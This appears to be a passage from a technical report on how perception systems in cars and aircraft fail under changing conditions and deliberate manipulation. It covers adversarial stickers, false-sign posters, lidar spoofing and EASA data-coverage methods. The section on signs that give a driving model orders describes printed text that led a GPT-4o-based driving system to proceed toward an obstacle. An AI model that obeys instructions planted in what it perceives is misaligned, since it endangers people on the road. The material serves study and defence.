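Engineers from the camera makers Universal Avionics, Collins Aerospace and Honeywell attended the February 2026 meeting at which the FAA announced the new installation rate. Cameras already in aircraft would still need new hardware. Because an airport's lamps are not part of any aircraft's approved design, replacing them does not prompt anyone to re-examine the camera's approval.

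Waymo, by contrast, could change its software within weeks but had no warning. Its cars had already encountered smaller outages, so the company could have asked beforehand what would happen if many signals failed at once.

The Welsh parliament published its decision on the default speed limit for drivers and had no list of the systems that had learned the old limit. The makers of such systems can list the outside facts that each component relies on and who can change them. For an infrared landing camera, the list would include approach lamps that emit beyond 1 micrometre, and the FAA as the body that could change them. For a robotaxi, it would include powered traffic signals and a working mobile network, and for a speed assistant, the default limit in each country. A maker that had listed the camera's dependencies by 2011 would have had thirteen years to develop a sensor that detects LEDs.

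## Altered signs and other deliberate manipulation of vehicle perception

A person who alters a road sign to mislead a car gives no notice and chooses the alteration because it causes an error. The FAA, by contrast, announced its LED approach lamps years in advance and did not choose them to blind a camera.

In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues misled a traffic-sign classifier by putting printed black-and-white stickers on signs. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) credits them with the first study of this weakness in such classifiers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a commercial car in real driving. The same year, researchers at Tencent used small stickers on the road to make a Tesla's Autopilot steer towards the opposite lane. In 2020 Nassi and colleagues made a Tesla slow down for a projected image of a pedestrian.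 Each of these tests covered only one or two systems, so they could not show how common the weakness was.

### The worst image within a limit

Let x be an image of a stop sign, y the correct answer, f the network and L the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. A manipulator looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S,

where S is the set of allowed changes, such as two brightness levels (of 255) per pixel, or any colours inside the outline of a sticker. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the loss small, whereas the manipulator leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make it large.

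A simplified network shows why a small change can be enough. Suppose the evidence z for a stop sign is a weighted sum of 12,288 input values between 0 and 1 (a 64 by 64 pixel image in three colours), and every weight is +0.05 or −0.05. If each value shifts by 2/255 in whichever direction lowers z, z falls by 12,288 × 0.05 × 2/255, or about 4.8. With the score formula from the fog example, a score of 0.95 drops to 0.13. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move z by only 0.04.

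A sticker affects fewer values but can change each of them more. If it covers 5% of the image and changes every value there by 0.2, z falls by about 6. Real networks behave roughly like a weighted sum for small changes, so testing with random noise or accidental dirt on the lens reveals little about the worst case.

A printed pattern on the road has to work in many images taken from different places, so researchers maximise the average loss over a range of simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. The resulting pattern is weaker in any single image than one made for that image alone.

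### Four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested several production cars against published attacks. They chose three attacks that hide a sign, meaning that the car fails to recognise it. Carmakers do not publish their networks, so the team computed the pattern for each attack on two public networks and tested whether it also worked on the cars.

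The four cars came from a list of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Wang and colleagues do not disclose which four. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked | Car remembers a sign that has disappeared |
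|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked (6.7%). In the original papers, the same methods succeeded on unfamiliar networks 51.6% of the time on average. Laboratory scores did not predict which attack would work. The method with the highest original score, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs.

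With only three runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts all sales of the five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of them.

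### Signs that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a design feature they call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still displayed the sign. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

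With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could read the sign, whereas a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the camera can read the sign over the last d metres, the car travels at speed v and the system needs t seconds to store a sign. It then has m = d/(v·t) chances. If the attack works with probability f at each chance, independently, the success rates for the whole approach are

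hiding a real sign: f^m
showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − f)^m.

With f = 50% and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and making a false one appear succeeds 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula, with a separate f for each stretch of road, to patterns they had photographed outdoors. One method hid the sign in 57% of images but would have kept it hidden for the whole approach only about 7% of the time, even against the network it was designed for.

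The formula also suggests that the slow test speed made the sign harder to hide. If a pattern has an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second and the sign is readable over 30 metres, a car at 5 mph has about 13 chances to read it and the attack succeeds 5% of the time, but a car at 30 mph has about two chances and the attack succeeds 61% of the time. The 6.7% figure from the car park may therefore understate the risk at road speed.

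Memory cannot explain the whole gap, because car 1 resisted all six attacks without it, and the only car that any attack fooled was car 2, which has it. Differences between the carmakers' networks and the public ones probably matter too.

A pattern's success varies irregularly with distance. With the focal length of 1,800 pixels used earlier, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide is 135 pixels wide at 10 metres and 27 at 50 metres, and a 5-centimetre sticker shrinks from 9 pixels to fewer than 2. One of the patterns hid the sign in 89% of images taken within 5 metres, 3% between 15 and 20 metres, and 75% between 25 and 30 metres. The pattern also looks narrower from an angle, and changes in light alter how its printed colours appear.

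A vehicle may not crash even if its detector usually misses an object. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail had no effect on a complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans its path.

### False signs

Wang and colleagues tested only sign-hiding attacks on the cars, but their formula predicts that attacks using false signs should work better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) supports this prediction with posters, designed with an image generator, that a camera system detects as a traffic sign but most people do not. Two production cars drove past the posters ten times in each arrangement and displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of runs.

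The cars passed on a sunny afternoon while an observer watched the dashboard, so the test measured what the cars displayed, not whether they braked. A false limit on the dashboard is a nuisance in most cars, but more dangerous in a car that adjusts its speed to the signs it reads, because a sudden drop to 5 km/h could cause a rear-end collision.

Of 121 people who viewed the posters made to imitate stop signs, 21% thought they saw a real one, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. In a separate comparison, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign when the image lacked the word "STOP", but a detector still did in 82% of images. The detector's rate was 69% without the usual colour and 62% without the usual shape. People evidently rely mainly on the word, and the detector more on shape and colour, which may explain why the posters fooled few people.

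A designer can make false signs harder to plant by requiring the camera to detect a sign several times before storing it. This also makes real signs easier to hide. The table assumes five chances to read the sign and an attack that works half the time at each:

| Detections needed before the car stores the sign | Hiding a real sign succeeds | Showing a false sign succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3% | 97% |
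| 2 of 5 | 19% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 of 5 | 97% | 3% |

An attacker can choose whichever attack is easier against a given design. Changing the number of detections makes one attack harder but the other easier, whereas a better detector, which lowers f, makes both harder.

### Lasers and mirrors against lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its own laser pulses. If stronger pulses from another source reach it, the lidar may record points where there is nothing or lose the points of a real object. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues report the first such attack on a vehicle at normal road speed, according to their own survey, which found that earlier tests had reached at most 5 km/h. They aimed a laser from up to 110 metres away at a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h and hid an object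 in at least 96% of attempts until the vehicle was 20 metres away. That is about its braking distance, so a car that first detected the object there would have no margin.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect a car-sized dummy and hit it. According to the project's website, the test took place at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. It shows that the attack can affect a complete driving system, but not what would happen at 60 km/h in a vehicle that also uses radar and cameras.

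Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them with a pattern to distinguish their own echoes from other lidars' pulses. These features also hinder attacks, but Sato and colleagues still erased at least 96% of the points in part of the field of view when they attacked lidars that mark their pulses. More secure patterns would need more laser power, which may harm people's eyes, or would shorten the lidar's range.

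A chip described in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) also marks its pulses by their strength. During an attack, checking for this mark raised the share of successful measurements of a pedestrian at 40 metres from zero to 73%. The designers ran the check on recorded data, so its performance in a running sensor is unknown. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the most effective kind of jamming turns the points into near-random noise, from which software cannot later recover the scene.

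An attack with mirrors needs no electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that flat mirrors could add or remove objects in Autoware's perception and cause dangerous manoeuvres. Marking the lidar's pulses should not prevent this, because a mirror reflects the lidar's own pulse with the correct mark. *MirrorGuard* (2026) presents software that removes the false points a mirror creates, but this does not bring back an object that the mirror has hidden.

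False lidar points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) showed this in city streets, where the many landmarks had made earlier attacks fail. The paper's defence compares the lidar's position estimate with one from the vehicle's motion sensors, which a laser cannot reach. Estimates from motion sensors drift, so the comparison works best over short distances.

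Combining several sensors gives a similar check, since a manipulator would have to fool all of them consistently, but the software that combines them can also be attacked. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most dealt with one sensor at a time, so there is less evidence that combined sensors are vulnerable than that single sensors are. Their own evidence comes only from simulation, in which a combined attack on camera and lidar produced a convincing false object.

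### Signs that give a driving model orders

Some research systems give camera images to a vision-language model, which describes the scene in words and chooses a manoeuvre. Unlike ordinary sign recognisers, the model can treat any text in view as an instruction, which is a weakness.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, optimised the wording, colours and placement of such signs. On road images not used in the optimisation, a driving system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the manoeuvre the manipulator wanted 82% of the time with a sign and 2% without one. With InternVL, an open model, the rate rose only from 33% to 51%. They then put printed signs in front of a small robot vehicle whose path was blocked. The GPT-4o version chose to drive on in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle, compared with 4% without the sign. One of the model's explanations mentioned a possible collision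 but gave the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

These signs do not depend on fine patterns, so they can work at any distance from which the model can read them. People who know the language can read them too, but the attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Burbano and colleagues did not test a production car, and the models they used are now old.

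A driving model has to obey road signs, so ignoring all text would be a poor defence. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives examples from edited street images in which a model turned right because of an advertisement and drove past a real "Road Closed" sign. A proposed filter that judges whether each piece of text is relevant handled both cases correctly. These two examples show that such a filter is possible, but not how often a manipulator could get past it.

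Other new systems use one network to plan a path directly from images. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches on such planners using recorded drives. On one drive, the collision rate of two planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. These rates are one sixth and one third, so they may come from only a few scenes. No patch made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way.

### What has happened in ordinary traffic

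No public report appears to document a crafted sticker, poster, projected image or laser misleading a vehicle in ordinary traffic. The evidence on such attacks comes from laboratories, simulators, closed sites and supervised drives, and Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A car that misses an altered sign behaves like one that misses a clean sign, so an investigator would have to examine the sign or the recorded images to find the cause. Still, one reason to expect few cases is that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag, which works on every model and on human drivers.

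Deliberate obstruction of robotaxis, by contrast, is well documented. In San Francisco, activists disabled them by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that it may not pass. In autumn 2026, police and Waymo linked a man in Denver to at least 30 attacks in which he threw eggs at the company's cars, some of which he had first stopped with his own car and surrounded with cones. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, prosecutors at first declined to bring charges because the eggs had caused no lasting damage.

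The cones in these cases are real and the detector identifies them correctly, but they cause a concept shift for the planner. In the training data a cone almost always marks road works, and the correct response is to stay out of the marked area. When someone has placed the cone to trap the car, the best response may be to go around it.

Some attackers use only their bodies. In January 2026 a man punched the windows of a Waymo carrying three people in San Francisco. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay in the car and did not take control of it, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). After six minutes the man stepped far enough away for the car to drive off. In July a man climbed onto a Waymo at a Los Angeles junction and tore parts from it while traffic stood still, as International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After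 Vandalizing Waymo* reported. After protesters burned several Waymos in Los Angeles in June 2025, the company said it believed the cars were burned only because they were nearby (CBS News' *San Francisco ICE protests prompt Waymo to curtail robotaxi service*).

### Why past frequency is a poor guide

Improving a lens-cleaning system has little effect on how often mud gets onto the lens, but people who deliberately manipulate vehicle perception can change their methods in response to a new defence. If a new filter stops 90% of the known patterns, errors from those patterns fall by 90% only if manipulators keep using them at random. Someone who can try 20 new patterns in private, each with an independent 10% chance of passing the filter, has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. That pattern may then work on every car with the same software.

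The manipulator also controls both unknowns in the error formula from the first section, r_out by choosing a condition in which the component fails and e by choosing a junction where every passing car meets it. The 3/n rule can bound the rate of accidental conditions, but not of attacks by a person who has not started yet. In Denver, one man caused at least 30 incidents in under three months in a fleet of just over 100 cars, and the rate could fall to almost zero if he stopped.

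Defences therefore need tests against attackers who know how they work. *AD²* (2026), which detects interference with a vehicle's cameras, assumes that the attacker does not know about the detector. It argues that evading the detector would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce amid background noise. This is plausible, but *AD²* did not test it.

The false-sign posters defeated several filters that the developers had not designed with them in mind. The table gives the success rate of the posters and, where *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports it, the share of real signs that the car's detector still found:

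| Filter | False signs that still worked | Real signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | Not reported |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

NutNet stopped the most posters but made the detector almost useless. ContraNet, which checks whether an image's meaning matches the detector's answer, caught the posters without text but missed those with text.

A common proposal is to switch to a safe mode when the system suspects an attack. In a robotaxi this usually means stopping, which is what someone using a cone to disable the car wants. *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites research showing that harmless-looking objects can make cautious planners stop and stay stopped. Waymo could let its cars push past cones, but they would also drive into real road works. A remote agent who can see the scene could tell whether a cone marks real road works, if the connection holds and enough agents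 are free.

A stored map is a stronger check on signs because an attacker at the roadside cannot change it. It would still list a stop sign that stickers had hidden from the camera, and it would not list the false 5 km/h limit. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested combine maps with the camera for this purpose. However, a map would lack a temporary limit that a road crew put up that morning, so a car that always trusted the map over its camera would drive past the workers too fast.

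## Which shifts data management can anticipate before approval

Before approval, a developer can film mud, fog and a whole winter, but not a sticker that somebody will design next year. Most of the changes described so far fall between these extremes, and the number a developer can prepare for depends on data management.

### From the ODD to a test set

In EASA's concept paper, the developer starts with the operational domain of the whole system and refines it into parameters for the learned component. This step adds parameters that describe the picture the component receives, and EASA's examples include brightness, contrast and blur from camera vibration. Height above the runway has a numerical range, but weather and time of year need a description in words. EASA asks specialists to review the whole list, which matters because no later count of the data can reveal a parameter that nobody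 listed. Werner and colleagues propose a method for defining the domains because, they write, developers get no further guidance on it.

The developer then states how often each condition should occur and what quality the data must have. The quality requirements cover accuracy, resolution, labelling, the ability to trace each item to its origin, and timeliness, which is the level of confidence that the data apply to the period of intended use. A landing camera in service from 2028 to 2048 would need pictures that still apply in 2048. EASA suggests ways to verify completeness, representativeness, correctness, traceability and independence, but none for timeliness.

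During collection, developers can fill gaps by altering existing images, such as by rotating them, or by adding synthetic ones. EASA warns of errors that arise when all the data come from one source or when the camera used for design differs from the one in service.

To check completeness, the developer can divide the range of every parameter into bands and count the examples in each combination of bands. A combination with no examples is a support gap that the developer can still close, unless the combination is impossible, such as snow at 35 °C.

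Developers check representativeness by comparing the frequencies in the data with the specified ones. Suppose the ODD specifies that 5% of approaches take place with the sun below ten degrees, and a set of 10,000 approaches contains 300 of them instead of 500. The chi-square test divides each squared difference by the expected number and adds the results, giving 200²/500 + 200²/9,500, or about 84. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 one time in twenty, so the set fails. A set with 460 such approaches scores 3.4 and passes. EASA wants developers to settle the requirements for choosing a test beforehand, so that they don't justify the result afterwards. But the test compares the data only with the specification, so a set can pass and still misrepresent the approaches of an airline that flies into low sun more often than specified.

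Such tests work for sun height or average brightness. Images are harder to test because, as EASA concedes, nobody can codify every background that may occur in them. For images, EASA describes a function, from its work with Daedalean, that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the right distribution. The developer checks, without needing labels, that the function gives high values for data sets from that distribution and low values for others. However, the developer has to supply those other sets, and if they contain only snow and fog, the check provides no evidence about a new type of runway lamp.

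Finally, the developer splits the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set. EASA asks that the test set share no data points with the other two and that it consist of real data where possible, with synthetic data for cases such as the edge of the flight envelope. If the model fails the test and the developer corrects it, the test set may no longer be valid, so a careful developer prepares several test sets.

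Splitting successive video frames between the training and test sets can put the same runway in both. The choice of held-back data determines which shift the test can measure. Daedalean, for example, found a much larger error on unfamiliar runways than on random pictures from landings used in training. Holding back the most recent year of recordings would also measure change over time, but only the changes of that year.

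### The 2025 proposal and what followed

These steps come from a concept paper that EASA describes as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The formal framework is to come from a November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07 (Notice of Proposed Amendment), which EASA says responds to the AI Act's section on high-risk systems. Article 10, in that section, requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

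Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reported that the regulatory team at CAE, a maker of flight simulators, reads the proposal as a set of high-level, technology-neutral requirements. On that reading, figures such as the number of test cases per condition would have to come from guidance and industry standards. The final wording was still undecided in September 2026.

EASA says the third issue of the concept paper is the last one planned under its current roadmap. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to operations in which the human is remote or absent. A pilot on board may notice that new approach lights look wrong. Without a pilot on board, either the data have to cover the new lights or the system has to detect that the data don't cover them.

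### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project to research how a developer could demonstrate that data are complete and representative. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. Its members were the French testing laboratory LNE, the safety consultancy Airbus Protect, and Numalis, a company that analyses neural networks.

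According to EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023), the MLEAP team explored more than 80 sources and analysed over 60 assessment methods. Fewer than ten works explicitly examined how particular factors affect the completeness or representativeness of data, and the team found no ready-made method for measuring such an effect. It selected 20 methods for testing, one of which concerned currentness, meaning whether the data are up to date.

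Early trials gave modest results. Principal component analysis compresses data into two or three dimensions so that people can look for gaps in a plot. It revealed peculiarities in the data of a collision-avoidance system, but the team thought that system was probably at the limit of what the method is suited to. Entropy, which roughly measures how varied the data are, gave only coarse information. A graph of feature combinations was easy to interpret, but the team had tried it on a public data set about the Titanic and still had to test it at scale. Quality requirements can also conflict, since removing irrelevant data may make the rest less representative.

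When the project ended, EASA (2024) still noted a lack of tools designed to assess completeness and representativeness. The concept paper already concluded from the project that developers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and extensive expert judgement.

MLEAP's three aviation applications differ in how completely developers can list their operating conditions. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes six numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Its network compresses standardised tables, so the developers know the complete ODD and can check it by computer. The second application transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, and its data must cover types of noise, accents, rates of speech and checkpoint names. A single new checkpoint name creates a support gap. The third looks for dents and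 lightning damage in photographs of aircraft taken indoors and outdoors. The conditions for a camera that looks for runways or pedestrians are, like those for the aircraft photographs, harder to list than ACAS Xu's.

### Counting combinations

If the ODD of a landing camera has 6 kinds of weather, 4 kinds of light, 5 states of the lens, 10 bands of distance and 8 types of runway, there are 6 × 4 × 5 × 10 × 8 = 9,600 combinations. Some will almost never occur in ordinary flying. If fog occurs in 2% of approaches, night in 20%, a dirty lens in 1% and a given type of runway in 12.5%, and all occur independently, they coincide once in 200,000 approaches. Collecting 300 error-free cases for each combination, enough to show an error rate below 1% by the 3/n rule, would require 2.88 million cases.

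According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), EASA anticipates a target of covering every pair of parameter values, which takes fewer test cases than covering every combination. The five factors have 424 pairs of values, and each test case covers ten of them because it has one value for each factor. Distance and runway type alone have 10 × 8 = 80 pairs, and a case can cover only one of these, so the developer needs at least 80 cases. Eighty are enough if the developer chooses the weather, light and lens for each case systematically. Adding a sixth factor with 8 levels would raise the number of combinations to 76,800 but leave the minimum for pairs at 80.

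Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Low sun on a wet runway produces a bright reflection, and dirt on the lens spreads the glare across the image. A component might work under any two of these conditions but fail under all three. The five factors have 2,652 three-way combinations, and 80 cases cover at most 800 of them, so at least 69% remain untested. Covering all of them takes at least 480 cases, because weather, distance and runway type alone have 480 combinations.

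One case per pair is also weak evidence. If the component fails in one of five foggy approaches at night, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the problem. A level such as "fog" covers varied conditions, since visibility may be 900 metres or 100. The 80 cases deliberately over-represent rare conditions, so the developer needs a second set drawn at realistic frequencies to estimate the error rate in service. The MLEAP team described the balance between representativeness and diversity as delicate.

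For road vehicles, *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* describes a semi-automated tool that uses AI models to check data sets for the attributes of an operational design domain. The tool would speed up counting any list of conditions in the data, but the count would leave out conditions that aren't on the list.

### The chance of meeting an unseen condition

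Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed an estimate for conditions that are missing from the data altogether. Suppose a team records 10,000 approaches, sorts them by kind of condition and finds that 20 kinds appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next approach brings an unseen kind is

number of kinds seen once / number of approaches = 20 / 10,000 = 0.2%.

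If the team removes one approach from the set, its kind is missing from the other 9,999 only if the approach was one of the 20 single examples. Repeating this for every approach would therefore show 20 out of 10,000 to be new compared with the rest. The next approach is in the same position as each removed one, so the estimated chance that it is a new kind is also 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. If another 10 kinds appeared exactly twice, the 95% range for this estimate is about 0.08% to 0.32%.

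The 3/n rule in the first section bounds the frequency of only one missing condition at a time, whereas this estimate covers all of them together and so gives a value for e, the share of encounters outside the tested conditions. A fleet that makes 1,000 approaches a day would at first meet an unseen kind about twice a day. If the component fails in 1 of 10 unseen approaches and in 1 of 10,000 others, its overall error rate is about three times the tested one.

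The team has to decide what counts as a distinct kind of condition. If it sorts landing approaches only by the parameters in the operational design domain (ODD), a condition that depends on an unlisted parameter never shows up as a new kind. The team must also count twenty approaches through one sandstorm as a single event.

A more serious limit is that the estimate assumes the next approach comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Suppose the team made its recordings in 2023, before the FAA began converting approach lights to LEDs. At the planned rate of 15 systems a month, 180 of the 1,032 systems change in a year. If all these runways have equal traffic, 17% of approaches to them then show lamps that are absent from the data, 87 times the estimated 0.2%. The estimate may have been right for 2023, but it could not account for a change that began later. Recording a million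 approaches in 2023 would have made it more precise but no better as a forecast.

A developer with several years of recordings can look for such changes by plotting when each kind first appeared. If the surroundings are stable, new kinds become rarer as recording continues. If three new kinds still appear every month in the fourth year, the surroundings are probably changing, or the fleet is moving into new surroundings.

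### The cases compared

The table compares thirteen changes from the earlier sections. The three middle columns show whether the developer could have known each change's kind, date and form before approval. "Kind" means the general type of change, "date" means when it reaches a vehicle or aircraft, and "form" means its detailed appearance or effect.

| What changed | Cause | Speed | Kind | Date | Form | Data that would have covered it |
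|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf or dirt on a lens | Weather, traffic | Seconds to weeks | Yes | No | Roughly | Drives with dirty and partly covered lenses |
| Glare, fog and dust around Teslas | Weather | Seconds to hours | Yes | Only for low sun | Yes | Recordings that also label cars the camera cannot see |
| Flooded fast road in San Antonio | Weather | Hours | Yes | No | Yes | Staged approaches that check whether the car stops |
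| Winter in a new city | Season | Weeks | Yes | Yes | Mostly | A full year of recordings, or recordings from a colder place |
| Power cut in San Francisco | Fire | Minutes | Yes | No | Partly | Simulation of the fleet together with its remote agents |
| Replaced camera | Manufacturer, supplier or workshop | One day | Yes | Yes, with notice | Yes, with notice | Paired recordings with both cameras |
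| New runway or railway line | Operator | One day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recordings from that runway or line |
| New Waymo release that misjudged waiting for school buses | Waymo | Weeks | Yes | Yes | No | Staged encounters with buses after each release |
| Hot pixels and weaker lidar lasers | Radiation, wear | Years | Yes | Roughly | Roughly | Recordings with artificial defects up to the end of service |
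| Slipped camera bracket | Vibration, shocks, repairs | An instant or years | Yes | No | Yes | Ordinary recordings replayed with wrong mounting angles |
| LED approach lights | FAA | Years in total, one day per runway | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Infrared recordings of LED lamps |
| Default speed limit in Wales | Welsh parliament | One day | In general | Only after the vote | Only after the vote | Old images with new labels |
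| Altered signs and false lidar echoes | Attackers | Any time | Yes | No | No | Known patterns only |

In every row of the table, the kind of change was knowable before approval, at least in general terms. Its specific form was often knowable too, but its date much less often. The table somewhat overstates what data management can anticipate, because it contains only reported changes and so omits any kind that nobody has yet identified. Hindsight also makes changes seem easier to anticipate, as when a flood leads people to think that every developer should have planned for floods.

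### Five classes of shift

Dirt, glare, fog, floods, winter and dark traffic signals are **listable conditions**. They already occur somewhere while the developer is collecting data, so the developer can record, stage or simulate them. It matters little when they will occur, because a component that can handle fog can handle it on any day. Data management can cover these conditions better than other kinds of shift, and Tesla's and Waymo's failures in them suggest missing tests, poor labels or a wrong choice of what to score.

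**Scheduled changes** are those for which the manufacturer or operator sets the date, such as a new camera, runway, railway line, city or software release. The original data often can't include them because they don't exist yet when the developer collects it. Data management is still possible if the company repeats it for each change, because the company can postpone the change until it has the evidence. If a supplier changes a sensor chip without notice, the company can't postpone the change.

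**Slow physical drift** includes hot pixels, weakening lasers, loosening brackets and branches that grow towards a railway line. Developers can measure its average rate and so test today for the condition of a sensor in ten years. The airliner camera that gains about 240 hot pixels a year would have 2,400 after ten years. Individual cameras differ widely from the formula's estimate, so a test with 5,000 would be more prudent. A shock can also shift a bracket suddenly, but the range of plausible angles is small enough to test.

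When a shift comes from a **third party's decision**, as with the FAA's LED lamps and the Welsh speed limit, someone outside the company knows about it first. Data on the change may not exist before the decision, or, as with the LEDs, may be available to anyone who asks. If a fact may change, developers can also supply it to the system as an input instead of having the system learn it in training, as the Maastricht control centre did with its grid of military areas.

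**Adaptive opponents** are the hardest class of shift to anticipate from data collected before approval. EASA asks for adversarial test cases, and suggests that developers use optimisation software to search for harmful inputs and add them to the data. It also notes that formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically, are so far limited to small neighbourhoods of individual inputs. A developer can therefore test a component against known methods of attack, but target frequencies and tests of representativeness have no meaning for adaptive opponents.

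### Would a wider ODD solve the problem?

Since nearly all the kinds of change were knowable before approval, a developer might define an operational design domain (ODD) wide enough to include them and collect data for all of it. This removes the gaps in data coverage that the developer can identify. It also makes responsibility clearer, because a failure in a condition inside the ODD cannot be attributed to use outside the design.

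But wider ranges of light, rain and speed would still omit the adult on the rental scooter and the bicycle hanging from the overhead wire, because they add no new parameters. Developers can add parameters after such discoveries, but the number of combinations grows. Ten more parameters with only two states each would increase the landing camera's 9,600 combinations to 9.8 million. Pairwise testing keeps the number of cases manageable by leaving most combinations of three or more parameters untested.

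A wider ODD for perception would also not have helped the Waymo that detected the water in San Antonio, or those that stopped for a school bus and then drove on to clear the road. Only a test that scores the vehicle's actions can catch such errors.

Concept shift is a harder objection, because it occurs inside the ODD. A data set of Welsh streets that was complete and representative on 16 September 2023 could have had the wrong speed-limit label for every lit street without signs the next day. A wider range of inputs would not have captured the change, because the inputs stayed the same.

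Very wide limits also make problems harder to notice, because a system that checks whether it is still inside its ODD will rarely detect an exit if the ODD allows almost everything. Tesla's public description of FSD comes close to such an ODD.

### Narrower limits, margins and conditions for new evidence

A developer can instead narrow the ODD to what the data support. EASA allows the learned component to have stricter limits than the system around it if the rest of the system handles the difference. Dropping night and two of the six kinds of weather from the landing camera's ODD leaves 4,800 combinations, half the original number. Excluding snow days loses little service, but excluding dark winter afternoons loses much more. The limit also has to be detectable in time, as the floods in Atlanta showed.

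Margins help when a condition varies along a scale. The developer collects data beyond the ODD limit, so that small excursions in service still resemble some of the data. EASA permits this in exceptional cases if it improves the model's performance. In the LARD 2.0 experiment, training on runways beyond the limits greatly improved detection just outside the ODD. The same approach suits bracket angles, hot pixels, fog density and the slope of an approach. It does not suit laws, the meaning of signals or the patterns of lights on school buses, because these do not vary along a scale.

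For changes that neither narrow limits nor margins can cover, the developer can record the facts on which the evidence depends and state in advance what happens when one of them changes. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes that significant changes trigger a new evaluation under a decision rule that the provider has defined and documented beforehand. For the systems in this comparison, such rules might look as follows:

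| Recorded fact | Limit | New evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and firmware version | Any change | Paired recordings before installation |
| Share of approaches with the sun below ten degrees | More than 71 in 1,000, if the ODD specifies 5% | New error rate for the actual mix |
| Type of approach lights at the destination | Any type absent from the data | Recordings with the new lamps |
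| Default speed limit in each country | Any change in the law | Corrected labels or table, and new test data |
| Number of cars that may need a remote agent at once | More than the largest number tested | New simulation of the fleet |

The limit of 71 allows for chance variation. If 5% of approaches have low sun, 1,000 approaches contain 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so chance alone would push the count above 71 only about once in several hundred checks. If the real share has doubled, the count will almost certainly exceed the limit. The check needs no labelled images because the software can calculate the sun's height from the time and position.

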